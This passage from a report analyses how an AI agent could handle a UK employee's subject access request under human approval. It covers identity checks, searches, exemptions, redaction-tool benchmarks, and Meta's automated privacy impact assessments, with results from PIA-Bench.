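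If Calder had never heard of the adviser, the shop would have had to withhold the file from the adviser and explain why. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes a comparable case in *Case Studies 2025* (2026). A care home refused to give a copy of a resident's records to a relative who was one of the resident's main carers but had no legal authority to act for the resident. The regulator approved of the refusal, noting that the home had instead offered the relative a meeting to discuss the records.

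The shop should keep a record of these checks. In its audit toolkit *Validating and managing requests for access*, the ICO expects organisations to verify the delivery address as well as the requester. A note of what the person provided, who checked it and when is enough, so organisations don't have to keep copies of identity documents.

### Clarifying and searching

Staff confirm Calder's identity and the adviser's authority on Wednesday 18 November. Under the ICO's detailed guidance, the organisation can count the one-month time limit from the day it receives the proof it asked for, so the reply is due on 18 December.

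After six years of employment, "everything" could mean tens of thousands of documents. The shop may ask Calder to clarify her request if it reasonably needs to, and the time limit for responding is paused until she answers. The agent drafts a question on Thursday 19 November, a person approves it, and Calder replies on Tuesday 24 November. The five-day pause moves the deadline to 23 December.

An agent could easily misuse this step by asking every requester to clarify, which the ICO rules out. The question can also disclose data. An impostor who is asked "Do you mean the grievance from March?" learns that there was a grievance, so the agent should not ask until staff have confirmed who is writing. If Calder uses a chatbot to reply, the exchange may grow longer without getting clearer. DAC Beachcroft suggests speaking to the person in that situation, and a sensible rule would be for staff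 to phone after one unsuccessful email.

Calder replies that she mainly wants her disciplinary file, her shift records and her managers' emails about the dismissal, plus "anything else". The shop can't force her to drop the last request, but it only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, so it can concentrate on the three things she named and search more lightly for the rest. The same limit applies to the metadata. Judge-Raza and Parsons explain that details such as file access times may be personal data, but the shop doesn't have to search every technical log.

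The agent proposes a search plan covering the personnel system, the shift planner and three managers' mailboxes from January to June. Once a person approves the plan, the agent can search and follow leads within those limits without further permission. If it discovers that one manager always calls Calder "Roo", it can search the three mailboxes for that name. It needs new approval to open a fourth mailbox.

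The search will return many emails that Calder only received. The ICO gives the example of an employee who was copied into 2,000 emails that say nothing about them. The employer can explain that the employee's name and address appear in 2,000 emails, or supply one as a redacted sample. But someone first has to check that the emails say nothing about the person. At thirty seconds each, that would take a member of staff almost 17 hours, so an agent could save a lot of work.

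Documents the agent misses are harder to notice. The search must include managers' "Deleted items" folders, and the shop must search archives with the same effort it would make for its own purposes. The shop can test the search by having the managers list twenty documents they know mention Calder and counting how many the agent found. A manager who handled the dismissal badly may leave documents off the list, so someone else should also contribute to it.

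The agent's access should be read-only, partly because in the UK it is a criminal offence to alter data to prevent its disclosure after someone has requested it. The log of the agent's searches could help the shop answer a complaint. In one of the Data Protection Commission's cases, a customer insisted that a retailer had withheld emails. The retailer provided evidence of what it had released, the customer had no evidence that anything was missing, and the regulator found no infringement.

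### Exemptions, the draft and the final file

The agent now has several hundred documents that may contain Calder's data, and the shop may be entitled to withhold some of them. British law has exemptions for legal advice, confidential references, management planning and the shop's intentions in negotiations with her. The agent may mark a passage and suggest a ground for withholding it, but it should not remove anything by itself.

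These exemptions are easy to apply too widely. Suppose the agent finds emails in which managers discuss whether to dismiss Calder, and marks them as management planning. In almost the same example, the ICO concludes that the employer must disclose the discussion because it concerned one employee and not the organisation's wider strategy. In an Irish case, an employer withheld a manager's opinion of a former employee, saying the manager had given it in confidence. The Data Protection Commission recommended releasing it because judging staff performance is part of a manager's job.

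Some emails will contain data about other people, such as the colleague who reported Calder. The shop has to consider whether it can hide the colleague's identity, whether the colleague consents, and whether disclosure would be reasonable without consent. Removing the name may not help if Calder can guess who it was. How accurately software can redact such details is a separate problem. Withholding the entire document is usually wrong. A pastoral centre in Ireland withheld a former employee's record because it also concerned a counselling client, then released a redacted version after the regulator told it to reconsider.

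The covering letter needs as much care as the file. It must explain why the shop uses Calder's data, who has received them, how long the shop keeps them and how she can complain. A model may invent a plausible retention period, so software should insert these facts from the record of processing. The letter should also explain any codes in the shift records. Reasons for withholding data can reveal confidential information. If the shop is secretly considering redundancies, writing "we have withheld the list of staff at risk" reveals the plan.

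Once the reviewer has accepted the file, software encrypts it, sends it to the adviser's confirmed address and delivers the passcode through a different channel. In Di Martino and colleagues' experiment, two organisations password-protected the file but emailed the password to the same false address.

### The decision matrix

The matrix below covers the whole request. As before, the strictest matching category wins and deadline tracking never stops.

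| Step | Category | Trigger | Permitted data | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a case and track the deadline | Autonomous | A message that may ask for personal data | The message only | Original message, arrival time, requests found |
| Acknowledge the request | Autonomous | A new case | A fixed text with nothing from any file | Text and time sent |
| Send an identity code | Autonomous | Identity not already obvious to staff | The name; software uses the contact details without showing them | Channel, time, result |
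| Accept the requester's identity | Approval | The correct code comes back and one record matches | Result of the check, date of the last change to the contact details | Proof used, approver, date |
| Resolve doubtful identity or authority | Escalation | A failed code, a suspicious document, a new address or a representative | The message and attachments, for the person who takes over | Whom staff contacted, how, and the outcome |
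| Ask for clarification or extend the deadline | Approval | An unclear or complex request from a confirmed person | The request and the volume of data in each system | Reason, approver, dates the clock stopped and restarted |
| Set or widen the search plan | Approval | Identity and any authority confirmed, or a lead outside the current plan | Names of systems, search terms, dates | Each version of the plan and its approver |
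| Run the searches | Autonomous | An approved plan | The listed systems, read-only | Every search, result and failure |
| Withhold part of a document | Approval | A possible exemption or data about someone else | The documents found | Passage, ground, reviewer's reasons |
| Handle legal advice or a live dispute | Escalation | A lawyer's name, a claim or settlement talks | Only what the agent needs to identify the document | Document number and the lawyer's decision |
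| Refuse the whole request, or reply that there are no data | Escalation for a refusal, approval for "no data" | A possibly unfounded or excessive request, or an empty search | Earlier requests and replies, or the search log | Evidence, decision, name of the person who made it |
| Send the file | Approval | A finished draft | One version of the file and one confirmed address | File fingerprint, address, approver, time |

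### Who should accept proof of identity

Having a person approve an identity check after the correct code has come back may seem wasteful. Much of the evidence also shows people failing to stop impostors. Staff accepted Pavur's excuses, and *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) notes that impostors have succeeded even where the data protection officer did the checking.

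Full automation is the better choice for some requests. A customer who logs in to her account to download her order history has given the proof of identity the shop normally requires, and the ICO says the UK GDPR encourages this kind of remote access. Calder can't log in, because the shop closed her accounts in June, and her file may contain sick notes and bank details. Her phone number could also be out of date, or someone else could have changed it last week by calling the personnel department.

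The approver should therefore only confirm that the contact details have not changed recently and that the record belongs to this Ruth Calder and not another one. They should not be able to accept weaker proof on their own authority. If a requester has a good reason for failing the normal check, a second person should agree to the alternative, since the postmarked envelope at the rail operator was this sort of exception.

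### The cost of asking for too much

Demanding a passport from everyone to prevent these frauds would obstruct the legal right of access. Boniface, Fouad and colleagues (2019) list the "abusive identity check" alongside impersonation among the threats in access requests. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Authentication for Data Subject Rights Enforcement* (2024) points out that demanding a copy of an identity document conflicts with data minimisation, and that a malicious recipient could use the copy to impersonate the document's owner. California regulators have fined companies over excessive checks.

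Extra steps also make people give up. *Streamlining personal data access requests* (Leschke, Kirsten and colleagues, 2023) describes requesters who fail at authentication or lose motivation, especially when it takes several messages. For *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?* (2021), researchers asked websites for the data linked to their own internet addresses, and some refused because an address did not identify one person. That answer had some merit, because several people can share an address and the website might have disclosed a stranger's data. The researchers also think the law's vague phrase "reasonable measures" may lead organisations to adopt weak or irrelevant checks.

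Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that five of every 1,000 requests come from impostors. Sending a code to the contact details on file stops four of them but causes 20 genuine requesters to give up, or five for each impostor stopped. Demanding a certified passport copy as well stops the fifth impostor but causes another 150 people to give up. That isn't justified for a list of shoe purchases. It is easier to justify for a file with medical records and bank details, but the shop would do better to look for a second check that is easier for requesters, such as a phone call.

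A real team would struggle to get these figures, because people who give up seldom complain. The shop should count the requests that stop at the identity check and call a sample of those people, using the phone numbers it has on file. It should also ask for no more proof than the data justify. The ICO considers it unreasonable to ask a current employee for a utility bill if the staff member handling the request knows them personally.

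### Who should refuse

The previous section's table put refusals under approval, partly because a refusal may count as an automated decision. Refusing a whole request belongs under escalation, the stricter category. If the agent has already written a confident letter calling Calder's request excessive, the reviewer starts from that conclusion. In an escalation, the agent supplies the case history and a person decides without a recommendation.

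The usual signs of an AI-written request are poor evidence for refusing it, even though businesses reasonably complain about the volume of these requests and letting agents refuse the worst ones would save time. Judge-Raza and Parsons explain that a refusal needs objective evidence, such as a pattern of repeated requests or a stated intention to harass, and that the use of AI isn't enough. Length isn't enough either. A small Irish publisher refused a broad request as unfounded and excessive because it would have had to review so many records. The Data Protection Commission rejected that reason and advised the publisher to release the data in batches. The publisher and the requester then agreed on a narrower request, which the publisher fulfilled.

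Repeat requests are the best candidates for automation because an agent can reliably detect that someone asked for the same thing three weeks ago. But the person may have a good reason to ask again, such as an incomplete first reply, and an agent that produced that reply is badly placed to judge whether they do.

Replies that the shop holds no data can stay under approval, because the reviewer can test them against the search log.

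## Redacting other people's data before disclosure

Ruth Calder's file now holds several hundred emails and records, many of which mention other people. Before sending anything to her adviser, the shop has to redact the file by removing or masking whatever it should not disclose. It has to hide enough to avoid exposing her colleagues without withholding data that the law entitles Calder to see.

### When a name stays and when it goes

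If the shop can't hide a colleague's identity, its decision depends on whether the colleague consents and, if not, whether disclosure would still be reasonable. The ICO's *Exemptions* says the shop must disclose if the colleague agrees, but doesn't have to ask. Sometimes it shouldn't ask, because asking would reveal Calder's request to the colleague, and an employee may not feel free to refuse. Without consent, the shop weighs the kind of information, any duty of confidence, what Calder already knows and how much the information matters to her.

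Suppose Tom Hale managed Calder's shift. In March he emailed the personnel department that she had been late four times. He was doing his job and she knows him well, so his name should probably stay. In April he wrote that Calder would cover his Sunday shift while he had treatment for depression. Calder should get the part about the shift, but the reason for Hale's absence should be removed, and perhaps his name too. Software that always hides "Hale" would wrongly remove his name from the March email, but leaving it in every email could expose his illness.

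A person's job doesn't determine whether their name should be redacted either. The ICO says a council should normally disclose the name of a social worker who wrote a report about the requester. In another ICO example, an employee accused of harassing colleagues asks for his data, and the employer withholds the names of the lawyers it consulted in case he harasses them too. The employer still has to tell him that it shared his data with the legal department.

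Redacting a name may not protect the person, as with the colleague who reported Calder. Someone who asks for the file on their own noise complaint will know which neighbour it concerns, whatever the council blacks out.

### How the software finds personal data

Fixed patterns, which programmers call regular expressions, describe the shape of text. A pattern for British mobile numbers might match eleven digits starting with 07. Patterns are fast and easy to check, but they can't reliably find names, which have no fixed shape.

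A trained entity recogniser learns from texts in which people have labelled the names, places and organisations. It uses the surrounding words, so it can identify "Hale" as a person in "Hale called in sick" even if the surname wasn't in those texts. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines a recogniser with patterns and checks, such as whether the digits of a card number add up correctly.

Unlike an ordinary recogniser, a language model can follow a written instruction such as "hide colleagues' health but keep managers' names". But a model that rewrites a text may add to it. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1 rewrote texts to remove sensitive content, 3.36% of the statements in the rewritten texts had no support in the originals. An invented sentence in a disclosed email could do real harm in an employment dispute. It is safer to have the model mark passages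 and ordinary software remove them.

The model should also receive a whole email thread at once. In the same study, a small model removed 64.1% of the sensitive information when given the full text but 55.2% when given it piece by piece, because a later passage can show that an earlier one was sensitive.

Hybrids divide the work, typically using patterns for numbers and a recogniser for names.

### Two comparisons of accuracy

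Redaction tools are usually judged on recall, the share of the items needing redaction that they find, and precision, the share of the items they mark that actually need redaction. When recall is low, people's data is left exposed, and when precision is low, the tool removes material that should have stayed.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four redaction designs on 100 invented résumés containing 900 personal details to remove and 600 business terms to keep. Patterns alone caught 88.9% of the personal details and took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per résumé. The other three designs caught every detail but took longer. Presidio took 37.59 milliseconds, patterns combined with Presidio for names took 30.23, and patterns combined with a bare recogniser took 13.48. All four kept every business term, although the researchers first had to stop the recogniser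 from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

The 100% result is weak evidence of performance on a real mailbox, because the résumés were short, shared one layout and used referee names from a list of five. The researchers expect every design to miss some items in real text.

*PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) studied language models using synthetic texts from the AI4Privacy collection, with 1,000 examples held back for testing. It also tested some models on an outside English dataset. The table shows four of its systems, a trained recogniser called BERT-NER and three language models. The times are for 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words.

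| System | Recall | Precision | Recall, outside data | Precision, outside data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-NER | 98.2% | 90.7% | 73.7% | 66.3% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-Q1, trained on the task | 97.8% | 96.3% | 68.7% | 86.6% | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the task | 96.2% | 97.5% | 70.0% | 82.6% | 1.6 seconds |
| GPT-4, shown similar examples | 90.0% | 88.6% | 77.6% | 91.4% | 7.9 seconds |

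GPT-4 had the lowest recall of the four systems on the familiar data and the highest on the outside data. The other three had trained on AI4Privacy texts, and much of what they learned did not carry over to the outside data.

Some of it may have come from how the collection was labelled. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) had a language model relabel a dataset from the same family under stricter definitions. In five categories, including passport and card numbers, 59% to 86% of the positive examples had the label only in the original version. One of these, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", was originally labelled as containing a passport number. Two other models agreed with the new labels in only about 70% of a sample of disputed cases, which means many of the old labels were defensible.

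Speed hardly matters for access requests. If Calder's file holds 500 emails of 500 tokens each, DeepSeek-Q1 would need about 41 minutes and GPT-4 less than four hours. The shop has a month to respond, so it has no reason to choose a faster but less accurate tool.

Results also vary widely with the text. Presidio found everything in the résumés, but its recall was 12.7% in *PIIBench* (2026), a mixed benchmark that counted an item only if the tool got its exact boundaries and type right. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as health data and criminal records, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as initials, while the other two found 78% and 84%.

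The German email test in *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) is the closest match to Calder's file. Its best recognisers, trained on similar emails, had a recall of about 94%. For medical notes, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) collects published figures from 86% to 99.6% and concludes that some leakage will always remain. The strongest language models of late 2026 are newer than those in these tests and may well do better, but a shop still has to test any tool on a sample of its own mail.

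### The judgement these scores leave out

The résumé comparison and *PRvL* both test whether a tool finds certain types of items, not whether it can decide what the requester should see. A tool with perfect recall and precision for names would redact Hale's name in the March email, and that would count as a success in both studies.

The résumé software first removes every mention of the person the document is about, but in an access request that person's data have to stay. The shop could reverse this rule by giving the software a list of Calder's names and numbers to leave unmasked, including the nickname "Roo". A reviewer would then have to check for anyone else named Ruth, because the software would leave their name unmasked too.

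People disagree about these decisions too. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. Participants hid 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered always sensitive and 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some hid nearly all the context-dependent items and others hardly any.

On 48 of the documents, the best model scored 0.81 and the participants' majority choices scored 0.77. This doesn't show that models are better at the legal decision, because the scoring generally gives no credit for choosing correctly whether to hide a context-dependent item, the participants were not privacy specialists, and nobody told the models who was asking for the document or why.

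*RedacBench* comes closer because it gave each model a written policy saying what to hide. The researchers used 514 real texts, mostly company emails, and 187 policies. When GPT-5-mini masked words, it removed 41.8% of the information the policies prohibited and kept 75.8% of the rest. Jeon and colleagues warn against fully automated redaction in legal, medical and financial work. Their policies mostly protect confidential business information, and none requires the model to judge whether disclosure would be reasonable without a colleague's consent.

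### From single items to whole files

One missed name can expose a colleague, so the shop needs to know how often a tool finds every identifier in a file. If the tool finds each identifier with probability *R*, and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all *n* identifiers is *R*ⁿ.

| Recall per item | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 200 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 73% | 29% | 0.0004% |
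| 97% | 86% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |

A file with 200 personal details may be only eight or nine pages long, since the 500 scanned pages in *LeakageBench* (2026) contain an average of 23.9 each. At 97% recall, a tool would miss six of the 200 on average and almost never produce a clean file. For a 95% chance of a clean file, it would need 99.97% recall, or one miss in about 3,900 details. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) says of its own tests that the share of documents with a leak grows with document length, even if recall stays the same.

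In practice, redaction tools often miss identifiers in clusters. *ClinFly*, a tool for medical reports, removed 443 of 449 identifiers from 50 reports, and all three of its serious misses were the maiden name of the patient's mother. A recogniser that misses an unusual surname once may miss it throughout a file.

Suppose Calder's 200 identifiers are 20 colleagues mentioned ten times each, and the tool catches either all of a colleague's mentions or none. At 97% recall, the chance of a clean file rises from 0.2% to 54%, because the tool has only 20 independent chances to miss someone. The average is still six missed mentions per file, so the files with misses now expose about 13 each on average. In the extreme case, the tool either redacts a file perfectly or misses everything in it, perhaps because the pages are scans it can't read. Then 97% of files are clean and 3% are completely exposed.

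Misses can also affect every file, even when most details are found. In the résumé test, patterns alone found eight of the nine details in each file but missed the referee's name every time, so no file was clean. If misses had occurred independently at the same rate, about 35% of the files would have been clean.

A team should therefore measure the share of files with at least one miss and look at what the misses have in common. *Morpheus* (2026), a test of a tool for Greek medical notes, reports this share, along with recall and a count of the medical terms the tool wrongly removed. The pattern of misses also matters for fairness. Yashwant and colleagues note that recognisers often do worse on names that are rare in their training data, so the same few employees could be exposed repeatedly.

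### Removing too much

Tools for medical research usually prioritise recall. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) reasons that a missed identifier is a disclosure, whereas a false alarm removes a clinical word. In an access request, a false alarm may remove the sentence the requester was looking for. The ICO's *Subject access request advice* says that "if you withhold information, you're denying those rights."

Redaction tools can miss many identifiers and mask many items they shouldn't. BERT-NER's scores on the outside dataset in *PRvL* imply that, for every 200 real identifiers, it missed 53 and wrongly masked about 75 other items. In *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a precision of 25% to 27% on legal and medical text, so roughly three in four of the items it marked did not match a labelled one. Its recall was 64% to 67%.

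These figures still don't count names that a tool recognised correctly but should not have redacted. If Hale wrote "I want her gone before the bonus is due", Calder needs to know who said it. A tool that hides every name would conceal Hale's identity and still score perfectly.

Redacting too much is usually less harmful than redacting too little, because the shop can restore a passage later and Calder can see that something is missing, whereas Hale may never learn that someone disclosed his illness. But Calder can't tell whether a black bar covers a phone number or the reason for her dismissal, so she may not know what to challenge. The shop can help by replacing hidden text with a short description, such as "colleague's medical information", if the description reveals nothing private.

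Consistent labels such as "Colleague A" help Calder follow a conversation, but if she works out who Colleague A is from one email, she can identify that person in all the others. The software also has to assign the labels correctly. In the résumé test, it gave a person's full name and first name different labels, which would make one colleague look like two in Calder's file.

### When software can redact alone

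Some redaction is avoidable because, as the ICO points out, the law entitles people to information, not documents. The shift planner lists everyone in the warehouse, but software can export only the rows with Calder's employee number, so nobody has to find and remove her colleagues' names. An agent can run this export on its own once someone has tested it. The agent can also mask other people's bank account numbers in fixed fields, since the decision is the same every time.

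For free text, the earlier cost rule works best with the expected number of misses, which clustering does not change. Suppose 500 emails contain 200 identifiers, each one exposed costs €500, and a reviewer catches 80% of the tool's misses. Reading the emails at thirty seconds each costs about €167 in staff time. At 97% recall, the tool misses six identifiers, and review prevents €2,400 of expected harm, far more than it costs. At 99.9% recall, review prevents only €80 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if each exposed detail costs more than about €1,040. Exposing a colleague's diagnosis could easily cost more than that.

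Even a tool with 99.9% recall would only have found the names, and somebody would still have to decide which ones Calder should see. Redacting emails therefore stays under approval. The ICO also expects organisations to record the reasons for each decision. Emails that could reveal who reported Calder belong under escalation, because the shop may have to weigh that person's safety against Calder's case.

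A second automatic pass helps if it catches what the first one missed. In the *REDACT* test, language models found most of the partial mentions while Presidio found almost none, so a language model is a sensible second check after Presidio. Another tool that relies on full names would add little.

Repeating a redaction method can remove too much legitimate information. In *RedacBench*, GPT-5-mini removed 63.4% of the prohibited information when it rewrote each text once and 80.9% when it did so twice, but the share of legitimate information it kept fell from 57.2% to 37.6%.

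The calculation should also include the cost of those extra removals. Suppose a second pass finds four of the six missed identifiers, saving €2,000, but also marks 40 passages that should stay. If wrongly hiding a passage costs €20, deleting them all automatically would cost €800. The second pass would still be worthwhile, but if the first pass had 99.9% recall, the second would save only about €67, less than the €800 it would cost. If the second tool only flags passages for the reviewer, checking those 40 at thirty seconds each costs about €13. Flagging is worthwhile in both cases, provided the reviewer judges the flags correctly.

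The last check should be on the finished file, because a name hidden on the page can still be in the document. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO's guidance on safe disclosure covers hidden rows and worksheets, active filters, metadata and ineffective ways of redacting. For example, a black box drawn over a name may leave copyable text underneath. Software can convert the file to a simpler format and search it for every name the reviewer hid. Some hits will be legitimate, such as Hale's name in the March email, so the agent should show every hit to the reviewer and leave it in place until the reviewer decides.

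## Automated privacy impact assessment at Meta and in tests

A mistake in a privacy impact assessment can affect everyone who uses a product, because the company relies on the assessment to choose the product's safeguards. A redaction mistake in Ruth Calder's file, by comparison, would expose a few of her colleagues. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has automated much of its impact assessment work, and researchers have tested how well language models carry out these assessments.

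### Meta's plan

For years, people at Meta reviewed almost every new feature before launch to check whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. NPR had obtained internal documents describing the new process.

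The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. It usually then receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements the product has to meet. The team confirms that it has met these requirements and launches. Under the old system, it had to wait for risk assessors to approve the launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

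The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic and thought automated flagging could cut duplicate work, provided that people checked the systems.

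Meta's *Privacy progress update* lists privacy as a core component of engineers' performance evaluations, which partly answers Krieger. It doesn't specify how much privacy counts when it conflicts with a launch date.

### Meta's reply

Meta told *Fortune* that it uses technology for "low-risk decisions" and relies on people for novel or complex issues (Burleigh, 2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy*). Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling the IAPP that NPR's report contained "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". In his account, people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and software applies them to each product. A person takes over if the software flags an issue or no rule covers it.

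Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two accounts differ mainly on what counts as a decision. Suppose Meta's staff write a rule that products must delete location data after 90 days, and a product team answers that its product collects none. The software skips the rule and the product launches. People wrote the rule, but nobody outside the product team judged whether it applied. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that people do not assess, which implies that some products launch without human review. Under the decision matrix, those launches are autonomous actions.

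### Job cuts and the current system

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cites a *New York Times* report that Meta laid off more than 100 people, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* says at least 100 were leaving or moving to other jobs, so the number of dismissals is uncertain. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes.

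Four months earlier, Meta had said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. That claim is hard to reconcile with Protti's explanation, at least for routine cases.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes the system as it stood in March. AI fills in forms, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still building the product. The aim is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases, AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy.

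Protti doesn't say whether experts double-check every case or only a sample. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, so 90% would be 1,620. Checking them all would take five or six full-time staff at half an hour each, or about 43 at four hours each. A company of Meta's size could therefore afford to have a person look at every one. Protti says the results of the programme are clear but gives no error rate, and outsiders can't calculate one from what Meta has said publicly.

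### What the FTC requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data under legal orders since 2012. In 2019 the US government accused the company, then called Facebook, of violating the first order. The company settled for $5 billion and accepted a stricter order.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. Meta must record the safeguards and the decision. If there is a material risk, it must also write a report on the data involved, what Meta tells users, the risks and the safeguards. The report must list any other safeguards Meta knew about and explain why Meta didn't use them. An independent assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years and may not rely mainly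 on management's assurances. The chief executive must review material privacy risks every quarter.

The order doesn't require a person to carry out the review, so automation does not obviously breach it. But a questionnaire that returns a list of standard requirements would not, by itself, provide the reason Meta rejected a stronger safeguard, so someone has to supply that reason.

The FTC tried to tighten the order in 2023. Its *Order to Show Cause* cites the assessor, Protiviti, which had found that the foundations of the programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing new products and features until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps.

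Meta challenged this in court. An appeals court revived the challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the government opposed Meta's next motion in April 2026. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November Meta was still arguing that only a federal court has authority over the settlement. The dispute began before Meta automated its reviews, and no regulator appears to have acted publicly against the automated reviews.

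### Who decides that a product is low-risk

Meta's defence depends on sorting products correctly, because the scheme is reasonable if only low-risk products skip human review. But the software sorts products using the product team's answers, and the same team decides whether to request a human review.

A team can give a wrong answer honestly. For example, a supermarket wants cameras to estimate shoppers' ages at the self-checkout. Its team will answer no to "Is this product directed at children?" because the cameras are meant to check the ages of people buying alcohol, but the answer to "Will this product record children?" is yes. With the first wording, the cameras could be approved as low-risk.

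Small changes to existing products, such as letting users add someone to a call, are also easy to misjudge because they seem routine. Meta promised that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC alleges that, from November 2018, a coding error let adults using the ordinary Messenger app add unapproved people to video calls with those children, and that Meta did not fix it until January 2019. The alleged error came years before the automation, so Meta's older process had not prevented it either.

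The FTC's order is a better starting point than the team's own impression. Its examples of material risk include products that Meta has never reviewed, products directed to minors, material changes in how Meta collects or shares data, and anything involving health, financial or biometric information. Someone outside the team can check most of these. A company could rule out automatic approval for every product that matches the list, whatever risk score the software gives it.

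Barber's matrix is weaker here because it requires approval only when an assessment's risk score exceeds a threshold. If the agent calculates the score and misses the main risk, the score stays low and nobody reviews the case. A trigger based on facts, such as the presence of children's data, still works when the agent misjudges the risk.

An agent can help check those facts. If the product team reports in the questionnaire that an app doesn't use location, but the app's code requests it from the phone, the agent should stop the review. It can also compare each update with the version that a person approved and detect new data fields. These checks are probably the best use of the code scanning that Protti describes, because the scan doesn't depend on the product team's answers.

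Meta also relies on audits to catch sorting mistakes, but small random samples can miss most of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 of the 1,800 monthly reviews involve serious risks. The questionnaire sends 81 of those to people, and the other nine are approved automatically along with about 1,700 harmless projects. If auditors check a random 5% of the automated decisions, they examine 86 projects a month and find one of the missed cases roughly every two months, by which time about 20 risky projects will have launched. Auditors would do better to concentrate on suspicious combinations, such as a project description that mentions schools and a form marked as involving no children.

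The earlier cost rule can be used to calculate how much evidence a company needs before calling a type of project low-risk. If an expert review costs €400, a missed serious risk costs €500,000, and experts catch 60% of such risks, review pays for itself when more than one project in 750 contains one. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the company would need about 2,250 expert-checked projects in a row without a serious problem. Meta handles that many in about six weeks. If a missed risk costs the shoe shop only €20,000, it would need about 90 such projects, but at 20 projects a year that would take more than four years. Meta could therefore gather good evidence for automating some reviews, though it hasn't published any. A small company that copied the scheme would be doing so without enough evidence.

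### PIA-Bench

In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can write the lists of risks and safeguards that form the central part of a privacy impact assessment (PIA). US federal agencies have to publish PIAs for systems that collect personal information. The researchers collected 499 PIAs from five agencies and compared the models' lists with those written by agency staff.

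The researchers could use only 73 of the assessments. For a fair test, the model must be given the description of the system without the agency's conclusions about it, and in most documents the two were too mixed together to separate. This ruled out all 200 assessments from the Department of Health and Human Services. Of the 73 that remained, 70 came from the Department of Agriculture and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They contained 451 passages on privacy risks and 831 on mitigations (measures to reduce a risk).

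Each model received the description, sorted under eight headings such as purpose, recipients and storage period, and could list up to ten risks and ten mitigations. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then paired each model's items with the agency's. It was instructed to accept a pair only if both items described the same specific issue, and to reject doubtful cases.

The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose the agency listed eight risks and the model lists seven, three of which match. Precision is 3/7, or 43%, and recall is 3/8, or 38%. The formula is

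F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.40. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model can't score well by being good at only one of them. If the agency listed ten risks and the model listed just one of those, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 would be only 0.18.

The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to reason step by step.

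| Model | Precision, risks | Recall, risks | F1, risks | F1, mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Random baseline | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

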